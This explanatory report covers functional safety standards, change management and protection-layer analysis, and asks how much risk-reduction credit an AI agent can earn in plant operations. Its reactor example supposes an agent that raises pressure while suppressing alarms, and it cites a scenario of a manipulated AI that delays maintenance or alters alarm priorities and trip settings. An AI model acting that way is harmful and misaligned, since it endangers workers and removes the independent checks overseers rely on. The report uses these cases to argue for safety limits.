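# Functional safety and change management as limits on the role of AI agents in safety-relevant operations

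## What functional safety and change management are

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly when needed. Change management is the practice of reviewing a change to equipment, software, procedures or staffing before it takes effect. Chemical plants, power stations, railways and other organisations whose mistakes can injure people work under both kinds of rules, which are decades older than the AI products now sold to them. Functional safety rules set out what evidence an organisation needs before it may rely on a system to prevent harm, while change-management rules set out who must review a change and when. Both apply to an AI agent because people may come to rely on it and because introducing it is itself a change.

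### A boiler and its cut-out

A gas-fired boiler illustrates most of the vocabulary. A controller turns the burner up and down to hold the steam at working pressure. If the controller sticks with the burner on, the pressure climbs until the vessel bursts. So the manufacturer fits a separate pressure switch, which closes the gas valve at a set limit whatever the controller is doing.

The formal definitions come from IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Many of them are collected in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international report on AI and functional safety. Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Here the hazard is steam and hot water under pressure, and the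 hazardous event is the vessel bursting. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to a particular hazardous event. Closing the gas valve at the limit is a safety function, and the safe state is one in which the burner is off and the pressure is falling.

The switch, the valve and the wiring between them make up the safety-related system, which carries out the function and which people rely on to reduce the risk. Under *Control systems*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), everything the function needs to work counts as safety-related, including utilities, so an electrically powered cut-out's power supply counts too. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft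 of the standard's third edition, notes that a person can also form part of a safety-related system, though it does not cover human factors in detail. For example, if a boiler had only an alarm and relied on an attendant to shut the valve, the attendant would be part of the system.

Functional safety is only one kind of safety. Omron's *What Is Functional Safety?* reproduces the IEC's example: a sensor that cuts the power to a motor before it overheats is functional safety. Better insulation protects against the same hazard but is not functional safety, because it does not have to detect anything or act. Designers should remove a hazard in that way where they can, and *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), a basic guide, treats inherently safe design as primary and functional safety as one further method.

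Each safety function has two requirements. The hazard analysis determines what the function must do. In an example from the IEC's (2022) overview of the standard, a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. The risk assessment determines how dependably the function must work, which engineers express as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest.

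### Random and systematic failure

The cut-out can let the boiler down in two quite different ways.

One kind of failure is physical, such as when a switch's contacts corrode or its spring loses tension. The standard's term for this is random hardware failure, which Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, quote as a failure that occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. Engineers can count such failures across thousands of identical switches, work out a rate, and fit a second switch if the rate is too high.

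Suppose somebody wrote 26 bar in the specification instead of 2.6. Every switch built to that document will fail to trip before the vessel bursts, and adding a second identical switch will not help. This is a systematic failure. It has a definite cause in the specification, the design or a procedure, it recurs whenever the same conditions do, and only a change to the design or the paperwork removes it. Peter Ladkin points out in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, that under the standard any failure of a safety-related system is systematic unless it is a random hardware failure, where "random" just "means that your kit breaks".

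Software does not physically wear out. Holloway, a NASA engineer, wrote in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)* (2015), a post to the same list, that a program does not handle a sequence of inputs properly one day and then mishandle the identical sequence in the identical environment the next. If it fails, the fault was there before the failure. Holloway added that this was a simplification which might hold strictly only for deterministic software.

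The caveat starts to matter with language models. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and signed by eight other security agencies, explains that engineers usually build some randomness into these models. The same question can therefore get a right answer now and a wrong one an hour later. The error looks random to the person asking, but it doesn't come from degraded hardware. The tendency to err is in the trained model, so every copy shares it and replacing the server won't remove it. The standard defines a systematic failure as one with a deterministic link to its cause. That definition fits awkwardly with an error that occurs one time in fifty, but the standard has no other category for it.

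AI also acquires faults differently from conventional software. A conventional programmer works from a written specification, and a reviewer can check the code against it. Machine learning is driven less by specification and more by observed data, according to the report adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, and if the data leave out important cases, the model is wrong about them. For example, data from ten years of normal boiler operation may contain no examples of a stuck burner. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, adds that AI development methods differ so much from those the safety standards recommend that developers will need alternative safety arguments.

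The IEC draft states that nobody can, in general, quantify the probability of a systematic failure. The standard instead sets requirements for how people specify, build and check a system, and lets them claim the target for a safety function if they have met every requirement. A high test score for an AI model is therefore not, by itself, the evidence that the standard requires.

### The safety lifecycle

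IEC 61508 arranges those requirements along the life of the equipment. For the boiler, engineers first define the scope and analyse the hazards, working out what can burst, burn or scald, how often and how badly. They set the overall safety requirements and allocate them, for example partly to a mechanical relief valve and partly to the cut-out. They write a specification for the cut-out, then design, build and install it. Validation then demonstrates that the installed system meets the specification. Operators run the boiler and maintenance staff test the cut-out at intervals, possibly for decades. Any alteration goes through a modification phase, which sends the work back to whichever earlier phase the alteration affects. The last phase is decommissioning.

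So much of this happens before anyone lights the burner because that is where the mistakes are. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) examines 34 incidents involving control systems, and the IEC overview sorts their primary causes by lifecycle phase:

| Phase in which the cause arose | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |
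| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |

Nearly two thirds of the failures were in place before the systems entered service. The sample is small (a fifth of it is about seven incidents) and the analysis dates from 1995, although HSE still considered the findings valid in the 2003 edition. The percentages are less reliable than the ranking, which puts specification far ahead and later changes second.

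Several industries have their own versions of the standard. IEC 61511 covers the process industries, which include chemicals, oil and gas, IEC 62061 covers machinery, and IEC 61800-5-2 covers power drives. IEC 61513 covers nuclear power, and its current edition (IEC, 2026) sets out one lifecycle for a plant's instrumentation and control as a whole and another for each individual system. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) go through the IEC 61511 lifecycle in *AI and Functional safety* and find that putting AI inside a safety function would add phases that the existing standards do not cover, such as data preparation, training and monitoring for drift.

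The parent standard, whose published edition dates from 2010, is being revised. According to IEC (2026), voting on the third edition, which clarifies the scope on AI, closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

### Flixborough and the control of changes

The chemical industry particularly associates later changes with Flixborough, a works in the north of England where Nypro (UK) processed cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. According to HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, staff found on 27 March 1974 that reactor No. 5 had a vertical crack and was leaking. The company removed the reactor and connected the ones on either side, No. 4 and No. 6, with a bypass pipe to keep production going. On the afternoon of 1 June the bypass ruptured. A cloud of cyclohexane escaped and exploded, killing 28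 workers, 18 of them in the control room. It was a Saturday, and the main office block was empty.

Nobody had produced a drawing of the bypass. According to Chemistry World, the layout was apparently sketched in chalk on the workshop floor, and the finished pipe rested on scaffolding. Staff did a few calculations on the pipe, but none for its dog-legged shape or for the flexible bellows, and they did not pressure-test the installed pipework. The official inquiry considered the plant well designed and blamed "a modification which destroyed its integrity".

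Investigators have argued ever since about what set off the rupture. HSE mentions a possible fire on a nearby 8-inch pipe. The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* describes another theory, in which water met hot cyclohexane and flashed into vapour; research commissioned by HSE in 2000 confirmed that this produces a sudden rise in pressure. The dispute barely affects the lesson about managing changes, because the plant was running on a pipe whose strength no one had properly checked, and it could have been checked without knowing the trigger in advance.

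*Safety under scrutiny*, by Jenson, Lawford and colleagues, traces major legal and cultural changes in process safety to the Flixborough disaster. Engineers Ireland gives the resulting principle that a modification must go through the same protocols, standards and testing as the original design. Hazardous industries apply this principle through management of change (MOC), a procedure in which people describe, assess, authorise, communicate and record a change before it takes effect. A replacement in kind, meaning a substitution that meets the original design specification, needs no such review. A new reactor No. 5 of the same design might have qualified, but a pipe in place of the reactor could not.

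Functional safety has its own form of change management, the modification phase of the lifecycle. This phase is narrower than MOC because it covers only safety-related systems, but it can require more thorough checks. Changing a cut-out, for example, may require a new hazard analysis and new validation.

IT departments use a third form, change control, in which staff test, approve and log each change to software or its settings. It relies on configuration management, which means keeping an exact record of which version of each item is in use. The IET wants that record to cover data, algorithm development, third-party libraries and open-source code as well as hardware when AI is used in safety applications. CISA likewise advises operators to treat AI as they would any new system in their operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. This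 means testing the AI for safety impacts such as delay and making sure it fits the existing rules on devices and connections.

One project can trigger all of these procedures. If a site lets an AI system adjust the boiler's working pressure, the operating procedure changes, which triggers MOC, and so do the software and its network connections, which triggers IT change control. If the new pressure range is closer to the cut-out's limit, someone also has to reopen the safety analysis.

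### Models, assistants and agents

"AI" in a plant can mean several things, and the rules bear on them differently.

A predictive model takes measurements and outputs a number, a class or a recommended setting. The German chemical company Evonik Oxeno runs such models at Marl and Antwerp. According to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*, they use more than a million pre-calculated simulations to recommend operating conditions within seconds, and in the published method operators review each recommendation before adjusting anything.

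A language-model assistant works with text as well, and answers or advises in ordinary sentences. The two kinds of system already overlap. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) describes an assistant that uses language models to analyse site data and advise control-room operators, who still take the actions themselves. In pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, it predicted alarms five to ten minutes ahead on average.

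An AI agent pursues a task over several steps and can use tools or take actions of its own. Today's agents are usually built around a large language model. Chemical Engineering's *The expanding role of AI in process operations* reports, for instance, that Schneider Electric has patented the use of AI to generate hazard analyses, with agents that identify dangers in a process and propose solutions, and is looking for companies to test it with. Most industrial agents do not operate process equipment. According to TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment*, they coordinate work, for example by picking the technician or the spare part for a job, and their use in production is still limited.

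Control engineers also use "agent" in an older sense. The "AI agents" that Aramco and Yokogawa commissioned at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia are controllers trained in a simulator by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. They run part of the plant, and Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* notes that the engineers left the underlying safety and interlock functions intact. The claim that "agents already control gas plants" is true of these systems, but it is very little evidence about agents built on language models.

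### The work in question

The tasks that an organisation might hand to an agent, in whole or in part, include these:

- Equipment control, which means moving valves, burners and setpoints.
- Alarm response: working out what an alarm means and what to do about it in the minutes available.
- Maintenance planning. Someone decides what to inspect or replace, and how long it can wait.
- Permits to work. A permit is a written authorisation for a specified job, often on equipment that staff have first isolated from its sources of energy and fluids. Human Reliability's *Human Factors Issues in Control of Work Systems* (2025) gives the clearing of a blocked filter during operation as a case where permits and isolations are critical.
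- Procedure writing, including the instructions that operators follow at start-up and in emergencies.
- Hazard analysis, the first substantial step of the safety lifecycle.
- Change approval, the decision that a proposed modification may go ahead.

AI is already used for several of these. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) collected 247 uses across 14 British sectors from HSE staff and an anonymous survey. A quarter of the uses involved writing health and safety documents, including risk assessments, and about a fifth involved controlling plant or equipment. The survey was shared mainly through LinkedIn, so these proportions reflect the respondents more than industry as a whole. One respondent uses GPT-4 to write safety documents for low-risk tasks and plans to use AI for inspections and permits too. Neither of the study's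 classification schemes has a category for approving changes.

An agent can have different levels of authority within the same task. If it drafts a permit for a supervisor to check and sign, it is doing clerical work, though errors in the draft can have consequences if the supervisor does not read it closely. If it issues the permit itself, a fitter may open a pipe without anyone else having checked the permit. For each task on the list, we therefore need to ask whether an agent can do it at all, and with what authority: to draft, recommend, decide, or act directly on the equipment.

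## How risk is divided among protection layers, and what an AI agent can be credited with

How much authority an AI agent can safely have depends partly on what could prevent its mistakes from injuring someone. Engineers in the process industries estimate how often something will go wrong, decide how often they could tolerate the accident that might follow, and use protection layers to make up the difference. A protection layer is a measure that can stop a hazardous event by itself, independently of the event's cause and of the other layers. The risk reduction that engineers claim for a layer is its credit. An agent may qualify for some credit, but it can also invalidate the credit claimed for other layers.

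### PFD and the four levels

Engineers rate a layer by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when something calls on it. A layer with a PFD of 0.1 fails one time in ten, so it makes the accident ten times rarer. That factor of ten, the inverse of the PFD, is the risk reduction factor. Each safety integrity level is a band of these numbers. PR electronics, an instrument manufacturer, prints the bands from IEC 61511 on a poster:

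| SIL | Low demand: PFD | Risk reduction factor | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The last column is there because some functions work all the time and others only when something goes wrong. A household fuse, an example from Ladkin and Littlewood's *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015), does both. It carries current all day and has to break the circuit during an overload. The useful measure for the first job is failures per hour, and for the second it is the share of overloads the fuse misses. According to Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), the process-industry standard sets the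 boundary at one demand a year, and a function that faces more than that is measured in failures per hour.

SIL 4 hardly matters in chemical plants. The second edition dropped its extra requirements for SIL 4 functions, and Primatech attributes this to a prevailing view that the level is too difficult to achieve and maintain.

Much of the PFD of hardware comes from undetected faults. If a shutdown system develops a dangerous fault once in ten years on average and staff test it once a year, a fault stays hidden for about six months on average before a test finds it. The system is therefore unable to work for about half a year in every ten, which is a PFD of 0.05. Testing it twice a year would halve the PFD.

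### Multiplying the layers at a reactor

The usual method for combining layers is layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, recount how a British task group proposed it for fuel storage tanks after the major accident at Buncefield in December 2005, to work out how dependable the protection against overfilling had to be. The core of it is one multiplication:

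event frequency = initiating frequency × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …

For example, a reactor could overpressure and burst if its pressure control loop fails, which happens about once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. An alarm then sounds, and an operator has time to bring the pressure down. This calculation uses a one-in-ten chance that the operator fails to do so, which HSE describes as typical for a well-designed system. If the operator fails, a spring-loaded relief valve should open, and its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.01. So the reactor would burst 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

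The company has set its tolerable frequency at 5 in a million per year, twenty times lower than the 0.0001 per year expected without further protection. To meet it, the company adds an automatic trip, a separate system that cuts off the feed and the heating when the pressure passes a limit. The trip needs a PFD of 0.000005 ÷ 0.0001 = 0.05, which is in the SIL 1 band. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, describes the same method of calculating a trip's required PFD from the initiating event and the target frequency.

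Now the company installs an AI agent with two jobs. It adjusts the pressure loop to get more product out of the reactor, and it hides alarms it classes as noise so that the operator isn't swamped. Either job might be reasonable alone, but if the agent misreads the state of the reactor, it can both push the pressure up and hide the alarm. The analyst can therefore no longer count the operator's response to the alarm as a separate layer. Without the factor of ten from that layer, the frequency before the trip rises to 0.001 a year, and the trip needs a PFD of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 range.

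The agent may also cause the protection to be needed more often. For example, if it runs the reactor nearer its pressure limit and changes the setpoint more frequently, control of the pressure might be lost three times in ten years instead of once. The trip would then need a PFD of about 0.0017, which is still SIL 2 but close to SIL 3.

| | Before the agent | Agent adjusts the loop and filters alarms | Agent also triples the demand rate |
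|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating events per year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| PFD of operator response | 0.1 | no credit | no credit |
| PFD of relief valve | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Bursts per year without the trip | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| PFD the trip needs | 0.05 (SIL 1) | 0.005 (SIL 2) | 0.0017 (SIL 2) |

The trip itself has not changed, but its probability of failing on demand is now 30 times too high. If it is the system described above, with one dangerous fault in ten years and a yearly test, the plant would have to test it every five weeks to reach 0.005 and every twelve days to reach 0.0017. In practice, the company would fit duplicate sensors and valves instead. The extra testing or equipment would be a cost of using the agent that the vendor's quotation won't include.

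A reactor can overpressure for several reasons, such as a loss of cooling or a blocked outlet. The analyst can work through each cause separately and add up the results. An agent that can move the setpoint is another cause, and someone has to estimate its frequency too.

### Why independence matters so much

Multiplying the PFDs is valid only if one layer's failure does not change how likely the others are to fail. Strictly, each PFD should be the probability that a layer fails given that every layer before it has already failed. This probability is close enough to the layer's standalone PFD when the layers are a spring-loaded valve and a distracted operator, but the two can differ greatly when the layers are two jobs done by one agent.

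Suppose one loop failure in ten comes from a misreading by the agent that also hides the alarm. The operator always fails in those cases, and fails one time in ten in the rest, as before. The PFD of the alarm layer is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, nearly double the assumed figure. If half of the loop failures have that cause, the PFD is 0.55. An analyst who knew the share could calculate the correct PFD, but nobody knows it for a newly installed agent, so the cautious course is to drop the credit entirely.

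Engineers call this kind of coincidence common-cause failure. The second edition of IEC 61511, as Primatech quotes it, defines common-cause failures as concurrent failures of different devices that result from a single event and are not consequences of each other. The classic causes are physical, such as a flood that reaches two pumps or a power cut that stops two controllers. Primatech gives the example of a hot backup controller, which stands ready to take over from the main one but doesn't count as independent because the same event can disable both. By the same reasoning, a second AI agent that checks the first is not an independent layer if both run on the same model or read the same pressure transmitter.

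The single event can also be an attack. Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, describes a manipulated system that still looks normal while it makes small changes, such as delaying maintenance or altering alarm priorities. Each change is plausible alone, but together they bring the plant closer to danger. Delayed maintenance is easy to overlook in a layer analysis because an agent that only schedules work has no connection to the equipment. But if the agent postpones the relief valve's yearly test by a year, the valve's PFD roughly doubles, and so does the frequency of the accident.

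Koelemij, who has worked in process automation for more than 45 years, says AI may optimise, advise and coordinate, but should have no means of changing trip settings, altering shutdown logic or suppressing a safety function. If the agent in the reactor example could raise the trip's pressure limit, one bad decision could defeat the loop, the alarm and the trip together. Only the relief valve would remain, and with the tripled demand rate the reactor would burst up to 0.003 times a year, 600 times the tolerable frequency.

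A designer can avoid most of these difficulties by claiming no risk reduction for the AI. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system that tells control-room staff how leaking hydrogen is likely to spread. The paper recommends that a conventional safety controller run the emergency shutdown and that the AI supply extra information independently of the controller. The designers did not include a non-AI backup for the AI because the AI is not part of the safety function. If the AI fails, the staff lose some information but the shutdown still works. The analysis of protection layers doesn't change as long as the staff don't come to depend on the AI in their own response.

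### The cap on ordinary control systems

Suppose the agent *is* independent of the cause and of the other layers. How much can the plant claim for it?

An agent that is part of the ordinary control system can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of up to 10. IEC 61511 calls this system the basic process control system, meaning the equipment that runs the plant from day to day, which is separate from the system that shuts it down. To claim a larger reduction for a layer in the ordinary control system, a company has to design and manage that system to the full standard. Derbyshire (2016), in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2*, notes that the first edition required the claim to be below 10, while the second allows exactly 10, which most engineers were already claiming.

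The second edition also limits how many such layers a plant may count within a control system that was not built to the standard. The plant may claim at most one if the control system started the chain of events, and two if something else did. At the reactor, the pressure loop is part of the control system, and in most plants the alarm is too, so the alarm counts as the one layer allowed. However well the agent performed, the company could not add it to the same control system and claim a further factor of 10.

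IEC 61511 also limits the first number in the multiplication. Nobody may assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 times a year. Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* calls this probably the most argued-over sentence in the standard. HSE applies the same threshold to continuously operating control systems. If a company claims a lower failure rate to show that a risk is tolerable, the system is safety-related. The reactor's control loop, at 0.1 failures a year, is already close to this limit. The company would have to count in full any increase in failures caused by the agent. But if the agent made the loop fail once in fifty years instead of once in ten, the company could claim almost none of the improvement, even though the reactor would be safer.

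The cap did not change when IEC issued the IEC 61511 series again in February 2026. That release is a discounted bundle of existing documents (IEC, 2026), and Part 1, which contains the rule, is still the 2016 edition with its 2017 amendment. A listing dated June 2026 has the same number of pages, 1,411.

### What a run of successes is worth

To claim a risk reduction factor of more than 10, a company needs the evidence that the standard requires for any safety-related system. For software, this evidence is mostly about how it was developed. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that many of the usual techniques do not carry over to machine-learning models, including formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program has some property. Researchers are still developing equivalents. A company might therefore try to support its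 claim by running a large number of tests on the agent.

If a system fails with probability p on each demand, its chance of getting through n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is 0.049. If the true PFD were 0.01 or worse, 300 successes in a row would therefore happen less than 5% of the time, so engineers say that the run supports a PFD below 0.01 at 95% confidence. The number of failure-free demands needed is about 3 divided by the PFD for 95% confidence, and 4.6 divided by the PFD for 99%. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives the number needed at 95% confidence as 30 for SIL 1, 300 for SIL 2, 3,000 for SIL 3 and 30,000 for SIL 4.

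For a function that runs continuously, the same rule applies to hours. To support a rate of one failure in 10 million hours, a company needs about 30 million hours without a failure. A single installation would take about 3,400 years to accumulate that many hours, and a thousand identical installations would take about three and a half. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* derives the same figure from a standard statistical table and notes that 12 million hours are enough under the car industry's standard, because that standard requires only 70% confidence.

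All of these figures assume no failures. A single failure raises the number of demands needed from 300 to about 475. According to Analog Devices, some stricter engineers regard any systematic failure as unacceptable, and would fix the cause and restart the count.

A language model can be tested on 300 simulated demands in an afternoon, but a real demand occurs at the reactor only once in ten years. At that rate, even the 30 demands needed for a PFD of 0.1 would take three centuries, so nearly all of the evidence has to come from simulation. The hard part is showing that the simulated demands are representative of real ones.

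Ladkin and Littlewood require the inputs in the tests to have exactly the same distribution as the inputs in future use. One of their examples is a program with a hidden maintenance mode, which a certain combination of inputs switches on and in which the program no longer does its safety job. The operating records do not contain that combination, because nobody thought maintenance was relevant. If the combination occasionally occurs at a new site, the program will occasionally fail there, even though the old and new inputs match in every other respect. In another case, a developer assured assessors that some software did not depend on satellite positioning. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

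Two of their other conditions are awkward for an agent:

- Somebody has to detect every failure. If an agent hides an alarm that mattered, and the pressure happens to fall back by itself, the log will record an uneventful night.
- The program's response must depend on the current input alone, or the program must return to a known starting state after each demand. A pressure trip can do this. An agent that carries notes from one shift to the next does not, and a success on Monday may say little about Thursday, when its notes are different.

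Ladkin and Littlewood also require the program to be deterministic, which rules out a language model that picks its words partly at random. This looks like the least serious obstacle, because the arithmetic also works for random events such as coin tosses, as long as the odds stay the same and the tosses don't affect one another.

The same limits apply to conventional software. When Ladkin and Littlewood wrote, they knew of very few cases in which anyone had adequately demonstrated the reliability of conventional safety software to an assessor. They reject the argument that 100 million hours without failure make an operating system good enough for SIL 3, because no one can show that the next site will supply the same inputs. A vendor that cites an agent's clean record at forty other plants is making a similar argument. Ladkin and Littlewood also found the existing guidance, an annex to IEC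 61508, sparse and sometimes misleading. According to IEC, the standard's forthcoming third edition revises the annex, with new explanations and examples.

### Updates and changing conditions

A run of successes is evidence about one version of a system in one set of conditions. Once the company changes the version, that evidence is about a system it no longer uses. The new version may well be better on average and still fail in a case that the old one handled.

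Derbyshire reports that when a company selects a device because of its past record, IEC 61511 requires the company to identify the device by revision number and keep it under management of change. If anyone modifies the device, the company must evaluate the modification and justify why the old evidence still applies. This is feasible for a pressure transmitter with a new circuit board, because an engineer can say what the board affects, but much harder for a retrained language model, because any of its answers may have changed.

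Frequent updates also reduce the number of demands each version faces. If an alarm filter meets one genuine demand a month and its supplier updates the model every quarter, each version faces three demands. If it handles all three correctly, the company can conclude, at 95% confidence, that its PFD is below 0.63.

A change in the plant does similar damage even if the software stays the same. Analog Devices notes that IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis of any difference between the old and new operating environments. For AI, Myklebust and colleagues list several changes to watch for during operation, including inputs that drift away from the training data and changes to other software that feeds the model. For example, a new feedstock might make the reactor heat up faster than it did in any test.

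Even a small shift in the demands an agent faces can undo the evidence from testing. Suppose an agent has passed 300 representative tests, but one in ten later demands is of a kind the tests did not include. The tests provide no evidence about those demands, so in the worst case the agent fails all of them. The company can then support a PFD of only 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.11, which is too high even for SIL 1. This worst case is pessimistic. Lohn (2020) tested several models in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* and found that performance declined gradually as inputs moved away from the training data. But a gradual decline gives staff no obvious point at which to stop trusting the system. An agent that adjusts the control loop can also cause the shift itself, by running the reactor in an operating region where nobody has run it before.

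*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) argues that AI capabilities are advancing so quickly that past failure data may not reliably predict future risks.

### If the agent is better than the operator

A plant gets a risk reduction factor of 10 for an operator, who is usually assumed to fail one time in ten. An engineer who has watched an agent outperform the night shift may find it odd to give the agent less credit if it fails only one time in a hundred. Koelemij expects companies to come under pressure to credit agents at least as much as operators, as AI systems consistently beat people at particular tasks.

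It is better to grant that AI is good enough and see what follows, because the reply that it isn't is now weak. Lohn could still say something like that in 2020, when the best image classifiers got more than one picture in a hundred wrong, although they already outperformed people. Models have improved greatly since then.

Suppose the agent takes over the alarm response with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01, while also adjusting the control loop. If its failures in the two jobs never coincide, it is ten times better than the operator, whose PFD is 0.1. But if a fraction x of loop failures come from an error that also makes the agent's alarm response fail, its PFD is x + (1 − x) × 0.01, which reaches 0.1 when x is about 0.09. So if more than one loop failure in eleven has a shared cause, the operator is the better layer, despite being less accurate at handling alarms. Alarm-handling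 tests don't measure x, because they don't include the agent's own mistakes in running the loop.

The other difficulty is evidence. Supporting the 0.01 claim takes 300 representative demands without a failure, on the version the plant uses. The operator's 0.1 is a conventional assumption, but Primatech notes that the standard's second edition calls for a human reliability analysis, a detailed study of how people make errors in the task, whenever a company claims that an operator's action reduces risk by more than a factor of 10. People and ordinary control systems therefore face much the same threshold, and an agent that stays within it is not at a disadvantage.

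Lohn points out that human operators differ, which gives some protection against all of them failing in the same way, whereas a fault in a model is present at every site that uses it. But Lohn also recognises that, because the copies are identical, a developer can test one of them in far more depth than any company could test its whole workforce.

The objection does succeed against a rule that would never give AI any credit. There would be a reasonable case for crediting an agent with a factor of 10 if it had its own pressure transmitter, played no part in adjusting the loop and could not hide alarms, and if the company froze its version and tested it on at least 30 demands that an assessor accepted as representative. At this reactor, an agent running in the ordinary control system would have to replace the existing alarm layer, because the standard allows the plant only one such layer. If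 the agent only alerted the same operator sooner, it would still be part of the operator's layer, since both would depend on that person acting in time.

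## How safety standards classify AI by technology and by use

An assessor can accept evidence about an agent only if someone has defined what evidence is sufficient. The evidence needed depends on how the AI works and how close it is to a safety function. ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged in 2024, classifies AI systems by both. Clause 6 sets out three technology classes, six usage levels and a table of what each combination implies.

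The document is a technical report, so it gives engineers guidance but no binding requirements, and it presents the scheme only as an example. When it was published, the mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some explicitly forbade it. The committee revising IEC 61508 has since taken up the three classes, so they now matter more than a non-binding example normally would.

### Usage levels

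A usage level describes how directly an AI system affects a safety function. The examples here apply the definitions to a reactor with an automatic trip.

| Level | Place of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety-related system, where automatic decisions are possible | A model that decides when to trip the reactor |
| A2 | Inside the safety-related system, with no automatic decisions | A model that looks for signs of a sticking shutdown valve |
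| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model that helps engineers write the trip logic |
| B2 | Only in development, for a function that cannot | A model that helps engineers write the valve diagnostics |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with a possible indirect effect on it | An agent that adjusts the pressure setpoint |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A report writer on a separate network |

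A2 is not always milder than A1. TR 5469 notes that the assessment can change with the diagnostic's role. If staff inspect the shutdown valve only when the model reports a problem, a fault that the model misses will remain until the valve is needed.

TR 5469's example of Level C is an AI technique that increases or decreases the demand rate on a safety system. The agent that tripled the demands on the reactor's trip would therefore be in Level C, although it had no connection to the trip. The level also includes AI that clearly adds risk reduction, as long as its failure would not make the risk unacceptable.

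For level D, the AI must be outside the safety function, and "sufficient segregation and behaviour control" must prevent it from affecting that function. One way to segregate the AI is to run it in a sandbox, which confines a program to its own part of a computer. This stops the program from interfering with other software, but a person can still read its output and act on it.

### Technology classes

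A technology's class depends on whether engineers have methods for showing that it is safe enough. They can develop and review class I technology with the existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that give the necessary risk reduction. For class III, the standards are not enough and engineers cannot identify such methods.

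A single product can contain elements of different classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network are class I because engineers can review them like any other software. The network itself is more likely to be class II or III.

The difference comes mostly from a model's parameters, the numbers that an engineer or a training process sets. Nearly all of the model's knowledge of the application is in these parameters rather than in its general form, such as a linear equation or a neural network.

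Suppose a learning algorithm analyses plant data and proposes that the reactor should trip when

P + 0.02 × (T − 150) > 10

where P is the pressure in bar and T is the temperature in °C. An engineer can see at once that the limit is 10 bar at 150 °C and 9 bar at 200 °C. The engineer can check this against the chemistry and the vessel's design, and then write it into the specification like any other trip limit. TR 5469 allows class I for a learned model of this kind, once engineers have analysed and validated what the algorithm found. So machine learning does not by itself put a system in class II or III.

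The engineer cannot check a neural network of several thousand parameters in the same way, because no single parameter corresponds to a statement about the reactor.

### What the combinations imply

Existing standards are enough for class I technology at every usage level. For class II at levels A1 to C, developers need those standards plus a set of requirements chosen for the application. For class III at the same levels, according to the table, no suitable set of properties and methods was known at the time of publication. At level D, existing risk-reduction concepts are enough for all three classes.

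In the table, systems at levels A1 to C must also finish learning during development, and only a level D system may go on learning in service.

Four systems at the reactor would come out like this:

| System | Level | Class | What the grid implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model in the trip | A1 | I | Existing standards apply |
| Neural network in the trip | A1 | II or III | Additional requirements if class II; no known method if class III |
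| Language model that advises operators on alarms | C | Probably III | No known method |
| Language model that writes production reports on a separate network | D | Probably III | Existing standards are enough |

A neural network's class depends on its task. If the network takes three measurements within a narrow range, engineers may be able to test that range densely enough and prove limits on the output. A network that monitors a reactor through a camera has far more possible inputs, and nobody can specify which of them should shut down the reactor.

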